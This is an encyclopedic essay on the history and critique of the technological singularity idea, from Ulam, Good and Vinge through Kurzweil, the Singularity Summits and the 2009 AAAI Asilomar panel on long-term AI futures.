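# The Academic Study of the Technological Singularity: Conferences, Critiques and Self-Examination

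## What the singularity claim says

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than people, or self-reinforcing technical change, would bring a rapid and radical break in human history. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows without bound, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, mostly outside the research literature. Academics began to hold symposia on it at the end of the 1990s, and they have debated ever since whether the arguments are sound and how anyone could test them.

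### A remark and an argument

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technology is in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. He put quotation marks around another of von Neumann's remarks in the same paragraph but not around this one, so the wording may be Ulam's own. Later authors have been less careful about the attribution. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), for example, printed it as von Neumann's statement in *The Singularity Is Near*.

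*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He considered it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He wrote that the first one would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later authors often leave out this condition when they quote the passage.

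Good moved quickly from "better machines" to "explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers filled in the steps in *The Singularity* (2010), before recasting the argument as numbered premises. Suppose people design a machine, M1, that is better than people at designing machines. M1 can then design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed M1, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to M1's successor and to every machine after that. If each machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows.

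That gives a rising sequence but does not establish how far or how fast it rises. If M1 scores 1 on some scale and each generation adds half as much as the one before, the scores run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Every machine is better than its maker, but none ever reaches 2. An explosion needs a further premise, that the steps do not shrink too quickly. The economist Robin Hanson raised this point with Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young AI theorist, on the Extropians mailing list in 1996. Hanson wrote that getting smarter might become harder so fast that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement, and that nobody knew enough to rule that out.

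### The speed argument

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) used a different argument to derive a timetable. He observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and assumed that the rate of this fall depended on the size of the computer science community. On that assumption, once machines can do a human researcher's work and are as numerous as the human community, the halving time drops from four years to two. Cheaper computing then makes it possible to run more artificial researchers, who bring the cost down faster still.

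Solomonoff wrote this as two equations. Let c be the size of the research community, with 1 as its starting size, x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers:

dc/dt = Rx  
d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Setting A at 0.1733 reproduces the four-year halving while c stays at 1. Combining the two equations gives dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2. Because of the squared term, the community reaches infinite size on a particular date, whereas growth proportional to its size would be exponential and finite at every date. Solomonoff put that date 4.62 years away for R = 1, where a year's spending at the starting price buys the equivalent of the whole human community. He got 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so a hundredfold cut in the budget postpones infinity by only about 17 years.

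He did not believe in the infinity, noting that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He described the expectation that undiscovered technologies would keep costs falling as a faith based on past performance. He instead forecast that the research community would be a hundred times as large within about 11 years of the starting point.

Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the argument for a "speed explosion", although Solomonoff's equations model the size of the research community, not how quickly each member thinks. Chalmers quotes the version with faster thinkers, which Yudkowsky published in 1996. In that version, computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third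 0.5 and the fourth 0.25. The total time for all the doublings, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, is exactly 4 years, because each doubling takes half of the time remaining. The tenth doubling lasts about 34 hours. The twentieth lasts two minutes and brings the designers to roughly a million times their original speed.

Physical limits stop the series before it reaches infinity. Chalmers points to relativity and quantum mechanics, and adds that finite energy would be enough to stop it even in a classical universe. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a faster processor has to be more compact. Quantum mechanics limits how many distinct steps a system with a given energy can take each second. These limits barely change the timetable. Kurzweil estimates that the brain's basic operations are several million times slower than electronic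 circuits. If the ceiling were only a million times human speed, the series would stop after twenty doublings, two minutes short of the four years, and the rise would still be nearly vertical.

The calculation is much more sensitive to another assumption, that everything speeds up along with the designers. If each generation of chips also needs six months in a factory, and the factory never gets faster, the intervals become 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 years, and they never fall below half a year. Their sum no longer converges. Speed ends up doubling about twice a year, which is fast but still ordinary exponential growth, with no date at which speed becomes infinite. Hanson (1996) asked for a more detailed argument that the doublings would continue, and objected that computer power is not the same thing as smartness. Yudkowsky later marked his essay obsolete and, as Chalmers notes, stopped endorsing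 its argument from hardware trends. More recent versions of the argument often don't depend on making new chips. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) includes a loop in which AI systems improve only software, such as the algorithms that train their successors.

### Vinge's horizon and Kurzweil's curve

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished a human-equivalent mind that merely runs fast, which he called "weak superhumanity", from a mind of a different quality. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years, would arrive at a single human insight. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, had applied the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence in a 1983 magazine article. The 1993 paper, for a symposium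 sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, brought the term to a wide readership.

Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become intelligent in their own right, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between a person and a machine, and biological improvement of the brain. Three of the four depend on computer hardware, and Vinge relied largely on the hardware trend when he concluded that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He called it a singularity because people can no longer foresee what happens next, and "our models must be discarded". He reported that science-fiction writers had already found they could not extrapolate past this point. Vinge read von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress.

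Vinge also described how he might be wrong, which few advocates did. Most participants at a 1992 workshop expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed. In that case, the computers of the day fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Vinge wrote that if the minority was right, there would be no runaway, and hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips.

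Kurzweil bases his case on the trend itself. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that evolution, first biological and then technological, uses the products of each stage to create the next, so its rate of progress grows exponentially. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually exhausts its potential, and a new method then continues the growth. His main evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing, while the technology moved from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits.

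From there Kurzweil generalises to technology as a whole, whose rate of progress he takes to be doubling every decade. This leads to his best-known figure, that the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The sum works if each decade is credited with the pace reached at its end, which gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and so on up to 10,240 in the tenth, for a total of 20,460. Using the pace at the start of each decade halves the total. A larger difficulty is that a "year of progress", unlike speed per dollar, cannot be measured. Kurzweil's evidence for it is a set of charts showing ever shorter gaps between milestones such as the first cells, writing and the World Wide Web. He answers the worry that the milestones are hand-picked by combining fifteen lists from different compilers. Pooling removes the quirks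 of individual lists but not a bias that all the compilers share, and people tend to remember recent events in finer detail than remote ones.

Kurzweil's singularity is also mathematically milder. He says that growth rates remain finite and that the "rupture" is how events would look to unenhanced humans. He rejects Vinge's wall because he thinks people can already make meaningful statements about life after the singularity, when they will have merged with their machines.

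### Three schools

By 2007 these ideas had become mixed together in popular discussion. Yudkowsky tried to separate them in an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which he had co-founded as the Singularity Institute. He distinguished three schools and gave each a modest "core" claim and an ambitious "strong" one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
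| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth curves that let forecasters date future inventions |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent than the new minds can predict anything about that future |
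| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, up to superintelligence |

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's curve of chip performance to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, contradicts Vinge's claim that no such forecast is possible. It also contradicts Good's claim, which implies that the curve should bend sharply upward once the machines take over the design work.

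Evidence divides in the same way. Kurzweil's 49 machines are good evidence that computing became cheaper at an accelerating rate. People led the design of all of them, so the plot contains no instance of Good's loop, and a curve regular enough to extrapolate counts, if anything, against Vinge. For the event horizon Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer: to know where it will move, you must play at its level. But Deep Blue did not design its successor, and its games carry no information about the pace of technology in general. (Even as support for Vinge the example is limited, since a weak player who cannot foresee the moves can still foresee who will win.)

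More recently, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has considered an intelligence explosion quite plausible, with AI systems improving very rapidly once they had automated all of AI research. *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* treats it as a separate and open question whether a large supply of such systems would transform the rest of technology within a few years, because a shortage of able workers may not be the main limit on technological progress. Good could therefore be right about AI research even if Kurzweil was wrong about technology as a whole.

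### Why the claim is hard to study

The singularity hypothesis has several versions, and a researcher who wants to test it must first choose one. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He adopts a moderate sense, which is Good's recursive mechanism with or without the infinities. A critic could therefore use the laws of physics to refute the strict sense without refuting Good's argument. The versions also differ in how intelligent the machines must be. Good required a machine that surpasses any individual, whereas Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) mean systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. A 2012 volume edited by the computer scientist Amnon Eden and others tried to cover the variants with a three-part definition.

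It is also unclear how to measure the intelligence that is supposed to explode. Chalmers assumes, for simplicity, that some measure assigns a value of intelligence to every system, and he illustrates the explosion with machines that become 10 per cent more intelligent in each generation. No existing test gives that percentage a meaning. IQ scores rank people against other people, so they cannot show that one person is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, let alone compare a person with a program. Muehlhauser and Salamon suggest defining intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used, but concede that the definition could be improved. The choice of measure matters because, on theirs, a system that achieves twice as much by using twice the hardware has not become more intelligent, though its effect on the world may have doubled.

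Nothing like the singularity has happened before. Vinge admitted that he could describe its aftermath only by analogy, chiefly to the rise of humankind, and one loosely similar case gives no base rate. He listed signs that it was approaching, including the automation of increasingly high-level work and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever sooner. But both would also appear if computers improved steadily without ever reaching a runaway.

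## The first symposia and the Singularity Summits, 1998 to 2012

### Vinge's first critics

In 1998 Robin Hanson published an online collection of thirteen short essays on Vinge's 1993 paper. Several of the contributors knew one another from the Extropians mailing list, and few doubted that machines would eventually outthink people. They mostly disagreed with Vinge about how fast this would happen and whether anyone could predict what would follow.

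Hanson's own essay turns on the difference between a bigger economy and a faster-growing one. If smarter or quicker minds make some kinds of production cheaper, he argued, world output jumps once and then grows at its old pace. An economy that normally grows by 3 per cent a year might gain 20 per cent in the year of the change, but the year after that it would be back to 3. He added that computers had been making engineers "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because chips had become harder to design in the meantime. A defender of Good can answer the first point, since an intelligence explosion consists of many jumps, each of which brings the next one closer. The second point is harder to dismiss, because better tools really did help to make better tools and the pace stayed the same. (Over the longer run of Kurzweil's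 49 machines, though, the doubling time did shorten, from three years to one.)

The futurist Max More disputed the step from human-level machines to superintelligence. He observed that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence but have not yet used it to make anyone much smarter. Even a very fast mind would have to wait for experimental results, raise money and work with slower people and companies. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He accepted that millions of fast minds working together would bring rapid improvements, so his forecast depends partly on how many such machines there are.

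The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to Vinge's horizon, arguing that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to influence it, because no present action would have foreseeable effects. He thought some predictions were fairly safe. He expected superintelligent machines to have the values of the people who built them, unless the builders made a serious mistake, so forecasters could start from the values influential people are likely to hold. Hanson complained that the "opaque wall" had become a mental block, and that Vinge's fans rebuked people who tried to look behind it.

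The AI theorist Alexander Chislenko questioned why forecasters should focus on computing power. He wrote that they had first been excited by the population explosion and then by energy use, and had moved on as each one slowed. They then turned to expansion into space, but left it for computer memory and speed before it had time to slow. He argued that people notice a trend most when it is about to peak, and that all of history then looks like preparation for it.

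### An exchange in *Futures*

In 2003, the journal *Futures* published a target article by Bostrom, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, along with five commentaries and his reply, *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*. Bostrom restated his three claims in the reply: that there is a substantial probability that machines will outsmart people within fifty years, that the consequences would be immense, and that people should therefore give the prospect serious attention.

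Ellen Jenkins accepted the last claim but not the first. She thought Bostrom had confused progress towards the modest goals of AI with progress towards autonomous, hyper-intelligent beings. She was also astonished that he thought cameras and robotic limbs would give a machine enough contact with the world. Bostrom replied that people with severe sensory and motor disabilities develop normal intelligence through very limited contact with the world. This is good evidence that limited contact need not prevent intelligence, but these people have human brains, so it doesn't show whether a program could learn as much from the same input.

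Jerry Ravetz argued that anyone familiar with the failures of large IT systems would soon lose the fantasy of computers getting smarter and smarter. On this view, software grows so bulky and full of errors that it wastes the extra computing power. Bostrom answered that the brain runs reliably on unreliable parts, so engineers who copied its methods could build systems that tolerate errors too. He granted that software was a harder problem than computing power or sensors.

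Steve Fuller, by contrast, accepted the fifty-year claim but doubted its importance. He argued that history changes course when a critical mass of reasonably well-off people can use some piece of knowledge, and that Bostrom had given no reason to think superhuman computers would reach ordinary households. Bostrom replied that programs cost little to copy, so many more AIs would soon follow the first human-level one. He also suggested that a few early AIs might design molecular assemblers, machines that would copy themselves and manufacture almost anything. The copying argument is strong by itself, but the assembler argument answers a doubt about one speculative technology by assuming another.

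Of the other two commentators, Graham Molitor accepted the claims. Rakesh Kapoor did not dispute them but thought intelligent machines undesirable, and he asked whether they would do anything for the 1.2 billion people living on less than a dollar a day. So only Jenkins and Ravetz disputed the probability, and "substantial" is a vague claim to argue against. Still, the exchange required Bostrom to answer his critics one at a time, which rarely happens on a mailing list. In his reply, he conceded that his title was badly chosen, since "outsmart" suggests machines that plot against people.

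### Hofstadter's symposia

By then Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had already organised two university symposia on the subject, one at Indiana in 1999 and another at Stanford on 1 April 2000 under the title "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" In the Stanford announcement, which the computer pioneer Doug Engelbart forwarded to a mailing list (Engelbart (2000), *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*), the organisers explained why they were meeting. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had each just published a book predicting that computers would surpass people intellectually and spiritually within the century. The organisers called the scenarios "surrealistic", but said that the two writers were not crackpots and that leading newspapers and magazines had often reviewed the books very favourably.

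The afternoon's sponsors were Stanford's departments of computer science and philosophy, its Symbolic Systems Program, two research centres, a television channel and a futurist club at the business school. Kurzweil and Moravec spoke, as did Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms. The panel consisted of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, the radio astronomer Frank Drake and John Koza, who invented genetic programming. Admission was free. The Integrity Papers' eyewitness report, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, describes an overflow crowd of 700 to 800.

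One of the participants' two arguments was about pace. Holland thought that researchers lacked a theory of intelligence, and compared the field with fusion power, which had made little progress after five decades and billions of dollars. Koza drew on his own experiments, in which programs evolve by trial and selection. By one attendee's admittedly hazy account, Koza had needed about 10¹⁵ operations, or months on ordinary PCs, to reproduce something like one second of brain activity. Kurzweil replied that a program has to learn a skill only once, after which anyone can copy it. Copying solves the problem for later machines, but Koza's obstacle was the computing needed to build the first. How serious that obstacle is depends on how many such skills a mind needs and how cheap computing becomes.

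The other argument was about danger. Joy feared that small groups would soon be able to engineer deadly germs or self-copying machines, and wanted society to give up the most dangerous research. Merkle opposed him because he thought that if responsible people held back, others would do it first. Kelly doubted that robots would replace humanity. In *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, a written version of his talk, he argues that new species usually settle into new niches, and that most extinctions have causes such as climate change or comets. The analogy is weaker for a newcomer as versatile as *Homo sapiens*, which has driven out many species.

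Hofstadter told the audience that he had stacked the panel. According to The Integrity Papers, he wanted people who would discuss how to live with such machines rather than debate again whether a machine could be conscious. Another attendee pointed out on the Extropians list that he had invited nobody who believes that intelligence requires a biological brain. This kept the panel from repeating an old dispute, but it also left out the most basic objection to the title question. When the crowd thinned, Hofstadter said he had heard nothing new that day.

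Speakers raised some of that objection six months later at Carnegie Mellon University, where Kurzweil, Moravec and (on tape) Joy appeared again. David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, argued that the mind is not like software running on the brain, because software can move between computers but a person's mind cannot move to someone else's brain. Raj Reddy, who had founded the university's Robotics Institute, expected none of the predictions by Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec to come true, because society would not spend billions of dollars on robots that exceed human abilities. *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000), Scientific American's report on the conference, nevertheless described the panel as "mostly true believers" who hardly debated whether the machines would be built and argued instead about whether they would obey.

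### Who ran the Summits, and who paid

Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program was host again for the first Singularity Summit, on 13 May 2006. Yudkowsky (2006) sent the press release to the Extropians' chat list as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. The release lists six co-sponsors, including the Singularity Institute, Kurzweil's website, a student association for transhumanism (the movement for using technology to extend human capacities) and Clarium Capital, the hedge fund of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Thiel moderated with Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director. The speakers included academics such as Hofstadter, Bostrom and Sebastian Thrun, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory, along with the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, the novelist Cory Doctorow and several full-time advocates.

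It was not entirely clear who was running the event. *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the blog Fight Aging!, described the institute as the principal driving force. Emerson wrote in to say that Stanford had organised the summit and the institute was one of several co-sponsors. A reader then quoted the institute's website, which gave its mission as accelerating the arrival of the singularity. Emerson answered that some of those pages were four or five years out of date and that he was not confident an intelligence explosion would turn out well. The reader still had a point, because a sponsor of an open discussion had publicly taken a position on the question being discussed.

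From 2007 the institute convened the Summits itself, and in later years it alternated them between the San Francisco area and New York. Admission was free until 2008, when the institute began charging for registration and accepting sponsors. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's tax filings, puts the cost of the 2007 Summit at $101,577. Thiel donated $125,000 to the institute that year, and two other large donors gave $198,000 between them. By 2010 the Summit was earning a surplus, but the institute still relied on Thiel. Its staff told Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that he had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it had raised over the previous year.

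The organisers invited opponents. The list of talks on the *Singularity Summit* page of MIRI, the institute's present name, includes at least one critic or sceptical topic for every year.

| Year | Place | Critics and sceptical topics on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | Hofstadter; the writer Bill McKibben |
| 2007 | San Francisco | Peter Norvig of Google; the roboticist Rodney Brooks, on the singularity as "a period not an event" |
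| 2008 | San Jose | The science writer John Horgan, in a debate with Kurzweil |
| 2009 | New York | Kurzweil, on critics of the singularity |
| 2010 | San Francisco | The biologist Dennis Bray, on what cells can do that robots can't |
| 2011 | New York | The economist Tyler Cowen, on the "Great Stagnation", and in a debate with the institute's Michael Vassar |
| 2012 | San Francisco | The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, on AI and "the barrier of meaning" |

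Even some of the organisers did not share Kurzweil's view that technological change was accelerating. In *Is technological change accelerating?*, a listener recalled Yudkowsky telling one Summit that he was agnostic on the question and that Vassar and Thiel were sceptics.

### Norvig, Kurzweil and steady growth

Advance publicity for the 2007 meeting, printed in Mediamatic's *The Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), included a question for the speakers about what had changed after fifty years of people predicting advanced AI. Norvig, Google's director of research, spoke about the history of forecasting and showed that some forecasts had been far too timid. In one novel, Arthur C. Clarke imagined a distant future in which one person at a time could search a few billion pages and wait tens of seconds for the answer. Twenty years after the novel came out, Google was searching tens of billions of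 pages for tens of thousands of people at once, in tenths of a second.

Norvig then turned to the economy. According to Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report for *Reason* magazine, he argued that global GDP had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 per cent a year for a century, with no sign of acceleration, and that life expectancy showed the same pattern. (The figure fits output per person; total output grew faster because the population grew.) If technology as a whole were speeding up, his audience might have expected to see it in GDP or life expectancy.

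Kurzweil replied that his projections of accelerating progress are generally about information technology, and that GDP leaves out how much more capable products have become. Bailey found the second point excellent and compared a 1977 Apple II, which cost about $7,800 in 2007 money, with a new iMac at $1,149.

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the rate of progress of technology in general doubles every decade, but computing is only one part of technology. The economist John Quiggin made the same point in *Singularity review repost* (2012), arguing that people whose lives revolve around computers have experienced extraordinary change, but that change outside that sector has become very slow.

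The second answer has some merit, since statisticians designed GDP for an economy of wheat and steel and struggle to value free information. But if they understated growth by the same amount every year, true growth would be higher but just as steady. The error could hide an acceleration only if it kept growing. If true growth had started at 1.6 per cent and doubled every decade, as Kurzweil's general claim might suggest, it would be 12.8 per cent after thirty years, and the statisticians would by then be missing 11.2 percentage points of annual growth.

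Kurzweil later made the case more vividly at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said that a $75 smartphone counts as $75 of economic activity although it holds a trillion dollars' worth of computing at 1960 prices. At that valuation, one phone would be worth about twice the entire output of the United States in 1960, which suggests that old prices are a poor measure of what computing is worth to its users. Bailey's account of the reply also includes nothing about life expectancy, which statisticians measure in years, so the measurement does not depend on prices.

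Norvig's evidence therefore counts against accelerating change across the whole economy. It counts much less against Good, because no machine had taken over the design of its successors during the century Norvig looked at. As a later report from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving argues, 120 years of steady growth cannot rule out faster growth in the future. Norvig still says, in an interview in Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Peter Norvig Discusses*, that he does not believe in a sudden "hard takeoff", and that AI will get better while people get used to it.

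### A stage without referees

Some attendees wanted more rigour. Jurvetson's *short attention span theater* (2006) notes that Hofstadter used cartoons at the 2006 Summit to attack Kurzweil's forecast that people would upload their minds to computers. In *Is the singularity near?*, a science blogger who was in the audience thought Hofstadter's best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. The blogger rated Kurzweil among the more rigorous speakers but still could not see much "science" in the ideas. Thrun, whose talk the blogger also valued, mostly described his laboratory's self-driving car and said little about the singularity.

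By 2009 the Summit had become a large production. In *Singularity Summit 2009*, Orban (2009) counted more than 800 people in the hall and over thirty talks and panels in two days, and judged it a resounding success. A correspondent for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal critical of transhumanism, was less impressed. When the moderator of a panel on scientific method suggested retraining scientists to work on AI, the audience responded with what the correspondent called rapturous applause. The correspondent had skipped the morning's opening talks and dismissed them as peripheral.

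Forbes (2009) found two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London because they considered the singularity vital to long-term investment. The magazine also reported that many computer scientists remained sceptical of the idea and of the "cargo-cult enthusiasm" around it. Its example was Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student at Berkeley, who had not attended. The people most inclined to dismiss the singularity had the least reason to attend, and because of this selection effect, neither the mood in the hall nor the balance of the programme could show what computer scientists in general believed.

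The speakers' reputations were a poor guide too. In his 2011 interview with the institute, Karnofsky said that many impressive people had spoken at the Summit but few had explicitly endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out. The staff replied that they did have impressive backers, chiefly Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They said Tallinn had spent several days around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of their ideas without finding one. Both men were donors, and Karnofsky had asked for achievements that outsiders could check, such as publications and patents.

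The format usefully put opponents in front of the same audience, and without it many listeners might never have heard Norvig's objection to Kurzweil. The institute also put recordings of most talks online, many with transcripts. Some talks were connected to work that was peer-reviewed or drew published criticism elsewhere. Chalmers, for example, spoke in 2009 and published his analysis of the singularity the following year.

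But the organisers invited speakers instead of asking for papers that referees could review, and a speaker who lost an argument didn't have to revise anything. In 2007 the entrepreneur Peter Voss told the audience that AIs would "almost certainly" arrive in less than ten years, and nobody required him to define what would count. Most critics also had no chance to follow up. Kurzweil appears on the programme in all seven years, whereas Hofstadter, McKibben, Brooks, Horgan, Bray, Cowen and Mitchell appear in one year each. Norvig spoke again in 2012, about handling large amounts of data. Bostrom's five critics in *Futures* reached far fewer people than any Summit, but each got a written answer that readers can still check against the objection.

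On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit along with the Singularity Institute's name and web domain. Kurzweil had co-founded the university, which taught business and government leaders about new technologies, and served as its chancellor. The university planned to expand the Summit to cover the subjects it taught, from AI and robotics to energy, medicine and entrepreneurship. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, told supporters in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that after twelve years spent largely on building a movement, the institute could turn to research under a new name. The institute set aside most of the proceeds for a team working on "Friendly AI", or AI that would be safe for people. Under the agreement, the institute was to help produce some of the later Summits, but its list of talks ends in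 2012.

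## AI researchers' own review panels, 2008 to 2025

### The Asilomar study

While the Singularity Summits were growing, the main professional society for AI researchers, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), began its own review of the subject. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. Under its terms of reference, which are still on AAAI's website, the panel was to consider when AI might succeed and what would follow, and to respond to fears that people would lose control of intelligent machines. The terms include references to both Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity.

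AAAI lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. Most were prominent AI researchers, such as Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. Thrun had spoken at the first Summit. The panel assessed claims made by Vinge, Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute, but the list includes neither man nor anyone from the institute.

The participants divided into three subgroups. David McAllester chaired the one on the pace and control of AI, Milind Tambe chaired the one on the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and David Waltz chaired the one on ethics and law. After several months of discussion by email and phone, 19 of the 25 participants met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Six of them presented highlights at IJCAI that July, in a one-hour public session listed in the programme as *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

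Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that they had picked Asilomar for the panel's meeting mainly because it was a fabulous place for a reflective meeting, but also for its symbolism. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Horvitz and Selman shared the biologists' sense of social responsibility and hoped to produce a report as crisp and readable as the one from 1975.

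They thought the likeness stopped there. The biologists had needed to act urgently because they had only recently learned to modify genetic material and had just been through a moratorium on the research. AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers called the pace somewhat disappointing. Some panelists believed the urgency about AI came from non-experts, and the chairs gave Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name as examples.

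### A conclusion without its reasons

In August 2009 the chairs published an interim report describing "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The panelists nevertheless agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, so that fewer would surprise their designers. The subgroup on control suggested telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists were comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems. Some panelists also recommended research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its variants, which the chairs expected would show how likely each variant was.

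It is awkward to assure the public that an event is unlikely while asking for research into what the event is and how likely it is. A panel could do both consistently if it had found every plausible version of the event unlikely, but it would then need a reason that covered them all. Horvitz and Selman recommended sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but did not set it out. They also did not say how many panelists were sceptical, how small they thought the probability was, or what period they had in mind. Tambe's subgroup had been formed to study the timing of disruptive advances, but the interim report describes it as a subgroup on "shorter-term challenges" and gives no estimate of when human-level AI might arrive.

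The remark about disappointing progress comes closest to an argument. Slow progress is a good reason to expect human-level machines to take a long time, but a much weaker reason to doubt Good's claim, which concerns what happens after machines take over the design work. The panelists' opinion deserved some weight, since few people knew the technology better. But expertise in planning or machine learning does not settle Hanson's 1996 question of whether each improvement in intelligence would be harder to achieve than the last.

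The panel seems never to have published a final report. Horvitz and Selman wrote in August 2009 that it had not yet done so, and Horvitz and Selman (2012) kept that statement when they reprinted the text in the volume edited by Eden and others. Horvitz (2024), in *A Moment in Time for AI*, looked back on the Asilomar meeting and cited only AAAI's web page for it. In 2026 that page offered the interim report, now labelled simply "Report from the Panel Chairs", with the slides from July 2009 and a link to a newspaper article.

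### Arel and Vinge respond

The 2012 reprint came with two short responses. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, argued that the panel was sceptical because researchers, disappointed that AI had not delivered the expected breakthrough, had fallen back on a narrow idea of what AI systems could be. He thought a breakthrough might come in the "not so distant future", probably with inspiration from neuroscience. He gave deep learning, in which layers of artificial neurons build up a picture of the world in stages, as an example of a promising method.

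Arel wanted researchers to assume that human-level AI was plausible and to ask how long people could control its development, whether they could keep it away from adversaries, and how such machines would behave towards people. He warned that dismissing these scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

Disappointed people can still be right, so his diagnosis of the panel's mood is not evidence that the panel was wrong. His argument for preparing is better because it requires only a modest probability of human-level AI, and the panel had published nothing to show that the probability was negligible.

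Vinge was much milder. He especially agreed with several of the panel's points, including that AI research is only one part of a very large human undertaking and that better collaboration between people and machines matters. He thought the most important safeguard was such collaboration, along with continued discussion. He also distinguished the singularity from climate change, because talk about the singularity is only partly about avoiding disaster and many people would join the effort "for happy reasons". He did not challenge the panel's scepticism or ask for the reasons behind it, although his 1993 paper was among the writings that had prompted the study.

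### Why sentiment changed

About five years after Asilomar, Selman explained in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, why many of his colleagues had changed their minds. He recalled that the 2009 panel had thought the field needed careful study but no urgent action. The panelists felt that the warnings of risk, which came from outside AI, were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Since then, a good fraction of AI researchers had come to believe that human-level AI and beyond was approaching.

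According to Selman, the main cause was that machines had begun to see and hear. For fifty years researchers had developed methods for planning, search and reasoning, assuming that something else would supply the perceptual input. Even Stanley, the self-driving car that Thrun's team built in 2005, "drove around 'blind'". Once perception worked, engineers could connect it to all the older methods. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were also investing in the field on an unprecedented scale.

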